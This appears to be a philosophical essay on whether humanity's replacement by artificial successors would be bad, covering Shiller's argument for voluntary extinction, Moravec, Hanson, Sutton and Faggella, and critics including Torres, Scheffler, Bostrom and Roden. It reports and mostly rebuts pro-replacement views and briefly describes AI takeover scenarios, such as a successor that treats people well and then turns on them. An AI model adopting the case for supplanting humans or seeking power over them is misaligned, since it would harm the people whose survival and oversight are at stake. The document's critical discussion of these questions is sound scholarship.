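These definitions leave open whether replacement would be bad. Torres distinguishes the process of *Going Extinct* from the state of *Being Extinct*, much as people distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent end would be terrible for those who went through it. On what Torres calls an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. On this view, if a superintelligence used good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and the species faded out over 120 years, nothing bad would have happened.

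On a *further-loss view*, it would also be bad that nobody came afterwards. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 how many people such a loss might involve. If the species lasted another ten million years and people lived for a hundred, there would be room for 100,000 lifetimes end to end. With about five billion people alive at any time, that makes

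100,000 × 5 billion = 500 trillion people.

Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, also count digital people living in computers throughout the universe. They estimate at least 10^58 future people.

These numbers give a strong reason to prevent an extinction that leaves nothing behind, but a surprisingly weak one to prevent replacement. If the loss is the happiness future people would have had, and artificial successors would have just as much, then hardly anything is lost apart from what people suffer on the way. Most of the 10^58 future people were going to be digital anyway. Someone who holds an equivalence view, as Torres does with some qualifications, can condemn a massacre as strongly as anyone, but the view gives them no grounds to object if people freely die out and leave the planet to machines.

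### The case for making way

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described the intelligent machines that would replace us as our children. He thought they would inherit our culture, though not our genes, and would then outgrow us. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that people should give these machines every advantage and bow out when humans had nothing more to contribute. He expected us to have a comfortable retirement first, since we might be able to build some superintelligences that would look after us for a while.

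Parents will die whether or not they have children, so they give up little by leaving the world to them. But humanity doesn't have to die of old age, and the mind children would also replace the biological children people might otherwise have had.

Robin Hanson has argued in essays that we should regard future AIs as descendants. They might well have values we would dislike, but so might our biological descendants in a thousand years, just as our own values would shock many of our ancestors. He suspects that much of the fear of AI is a fear of change. This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to the AIs' strange values. But a woman in 1600 who knew that her descendants would abandon her religion might still have preferred them to strangers. She could also be confident that they would feel joy and pain, while nobody can yet be confident that an AI would.

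In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, turned the case into an argument:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds with whatever morally relevant traits we choose, including consciousness, and to leave out human vices such as cruelty.
2. These creatures could have much better lives than humans, and make more efficient use of the same resources.
3. If we can make life much better for future generations without giving up very much ourselves, we should do it, even if this changes who will exist.
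4. So once we can make such creatures, we should arrange for the human race to die out and devote the resources to them.

Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a view most people already accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by heating the planet for later generations. Our choices about energy affect who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who suffer from the heat in 2200 would never have existed if we had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, we haven't made them worse off. The wrong must therefore lie in bringing about worse lives when better ones were possible. Shiller sees no good reason why we should have to make sacrifices to avoid a worse future but not to bring about a better one.

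He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, and he rules out force and suicide. People would keep the right to have children. He imagines that each generation might be smaller than the last, and that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

One objection to replacing humans with artificial creatures is that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. Shiller replies that designers could include as much imperfection as is good for a creature, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us the right amount. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks starting from scratch would be easier, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and land. A third objection is that humans add to the variety of the world. He answers that artificial creatures could vary more, and that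 we could keep a few small human communities for diversity.

That concession weakens Shiller's case for extinction more than he suggests. If the good that artificial creatures enjoy is roughly proportional to the resources they use, setting aside 1 percent for humans would reduce that good by only about 1 percent. Anyone who thinks human survival is worth this loss can accept his premises and still reject extinction. His argument then supports a form of coexistence in which humans have a small share of the resources.

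### The case against

Shiller's third premise applies only if the harm to living people is comparatively small. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we value depends on our expecting others to come after us, and that many people would become despondent if they knew humanity was about to end. Artificial successors would prevent some of this harm but not all. A mathematician could expect them to continue her work, but a doctor developing a cure for croup, a children's disease, would have little reason to expect them to need it.

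Other critics appeal to loyalty. Finneron-Burns borrows Bernard Williams's answer that it matters to *us* that humans make the discoveries and write the music, even if it may not matter from the point of view of the universe. Shiller compares such attachments to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. But speakers of a dying language can try to save it without thinking less of Spanish speakers. Such loyalty can justify keeping humanity going, though it couldn't justify exterminating harmless successors who already existed.

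Finneron-Burns goes further and holds that a future with intelligent life but no humans would be no better than human extinction. This is hard to believe if the successors are happy. Someone might much prefer a world with people in it and still think a planet full of contented machines would be better than a dead one.

The most serious worry is that the successors might feel nothing. Shiller assumes we could make conscious machines, but he grants that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know we had succeeded. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared a world of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them to a Disneyland without children. He plainly thought this would be a disaster. Yet by his own definition humanity would have survived, since the machines would be intelligent and would come from Earth.

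How much weight this worry has depends on how one treats long odds. Suppose that a world of conscious successors would be worth *k* times as much as a human one, that a world of unconscious ones would be worth nothing, and that the probability of consciousness is *p*. On a simple expected-value calculation, replacement is better than carrying on as we are if

p × k > 1.

If *k* is 1,000, even a 1 percent chance of consciousness is enough, because the product is 10. An enthusiast could therefore be almost sure that the machines would feel nothing and still recommend replacement. But this calculation compares replacement only with a world without successors. Coexistence would keep most of the possible gain, and conscious people would remain if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

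### Who argued what in 2025 and 2026

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that digital intelligence or augmented humans would inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that nobody governs the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that people should welcome the result, though he suggested that we could choose to be proud of such minds, as we are of our children.

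In June 2025, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco on what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. Because he sets this condition, he isn't committed to welcoming every AI, but he needs some way of telling whether one is worthy.

Torres is the most persistent critic of such ideas. In *Four Key Concepts*, Torres classes the wish to replace our species as "pro-extinctionism" and finds it widespread in the technology industry. The label fits Shiller, though he rules out force. Torres also applies it to leading transhumanists and longtermists, partly because Torres thinks *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans. But someone who wants people and posthumans to live side by side does not want extinction, though they are terribly mistaken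 about what will happen if Torres's forecast is right.

Torres also objects to the "digital eugenics" they see in work by the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça on what our artificial descendants might be like. *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* is a reply to Torres in the same journal. The Nation's author page, *Émile Torres*, lists a July 2026 article about the "merge" with AI and the push to digitise the whole world, "including humanity itself".

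In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers using anything like present training methods cannot choose what goals their AI systems end up with. If they are right, Shiller's first premise is false for any AI that people are likely to build soon. Someone could accept their argument and still think that a successor with well-chosen traits would be good.

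### Roden's impasse

Sutton, Shiller and Faggella all assume that people can judge whether a successor would be good. David Roden doubts this, and calls the resulting problem the *posthuman impasse*. People could *account* for posthumans by weighing what their lives and effects would be like before doing anything that might produce them, or *discount* them and consider only what technology will do to humans and modestly enhanced humans. Accounting may be impossible if posthumans are strange enough, but discounting seems irresponsible because human actions would have produced them.

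Roden illustrates the problem with *Accelerando*, a novel by Charles Stross in which software agents trade too fast for any creature with a personal consciousness to keep up. The agents grind up inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. Stross could decide that this was a bad world because he had invented it. Roden thinks that if we met real posthumans, we couldn't assume that a world of posthumans without humans was worse than one of humans without posthumans.

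If humans had a fixed essence, we could judge each kind of posthuman by what it had lost. For example, if the capacity to choose one's own life were essential to being human, it would clearly be a loss if our successors stopped being human by losing that capacity. Roden doesn't want to rely on an essence, so he can't use this method.

Roden doubts that anyone could judge posthumans in advance, partly because of how technology develops. Only a working model can prove for certain that an untried technology is feasible, so we can't know which kinds of posthuman are possible until the relevant technology exists. He expects their appearance to be *diachronically emergent*, which means that nobody could infer the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. Once it had happened, people might be able to predict later cases of the same kind. He therefore recommends making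 posthumans, or becoming them, in order to judge them. In 2011 he preferred becoming them to watching, because participants might be able to shape what posthuman life was like.

The argument is weakest where it moves from judging posthumans to making them. A council that is thinking of building a dam ought to find out what it would do to the valley. It can't meet that duty by building the dam, and if it decides not to build, it no longer has the duty. Likewise, we have a duty to account for posthumans only if we do things that might produce them. People who became posthuman might also be poor judges, since they might approve of the change only because it had altered their standards.

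The obvious objection is that we should be cautious. Roden fairly replies that the strictest form of caution would forbid nearly every decision about technology. To a milder form, which requires evidence of danger, he replies that people must at least get close enough to the change for such evidence to appear. He compares our position to that of nineteenth-century readers of George Boole's and Gottlob Frege's logic, who could not have guessed that it would lead to programming languages.

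That comparison shows that harmless-looking research can have enormous effects, but not that people who see a danger should keep going. If the warning signs appear only at the last moment, a cautious person has good reason to approach slowly and make sure she can still stop.

In 2011 Roden had given another reply, that precaution makes sense only if we know the worst case, and that we can't know it for posthumans. But we don't need to know the worst case to avoid an outcome that is bad enough, and Roden's later paper mentions the rapid extinction of all humans as a possibility.

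### Judging what we can't understand

If waiting to see is too dangerous, people need ways to judge a successor that don't depend on understanding its thoughts. Moravec and Hanson rely mainly on its *origin*. The record of who built a machine, and from what, stays the same however strange the machine becomes. But kind parents sometimes have cruel children, and a mind that learned from everything people have written could have learned from the worst of it. Origin also doesn't show whether the successor feels anything.

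To judge whether humanity had survived, Bostrom, who once hoped to forecast the future from a superintelligence's values, might look at the values it started with. Its makers could discuss these in terms they understood. But they might fail to give it the values they intended, or it might not keep them. Even if they succeeded and it kept those values, it would preserve its makers' mistakes. For example, if Virginian planters had built a machine in 1800 to protect property, it would have gone on returning runaway slaves.

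One could also judge the *process that produced the successor*, by asking whether people agreed to each step and could have stopped. This matters a great deal to the people affected, and we can check whether there was a vote without understanding the successor. But people can't give informed consent to something no one can explain to them. A fair process can also still produce a monster, and a child born to a couple in a forced marriage is in no way to blame for how the marriage came about.

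How a successor treats the people who remain is the easiest thing for them to check. They can tell whether they have enough to eat, whether they can refuse its requests, and whether their neighbours keep disappearing. But it might treat them well while running billions of miserable minds inside its computers, where people would never see them. Good treatment so far is also a limited guide to future treatment. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the man who has fed a chicken every day of its life may in the end wring its neck. After a complete replacement, no people would be left to check, although the way they had died could still be evidence against the successor.
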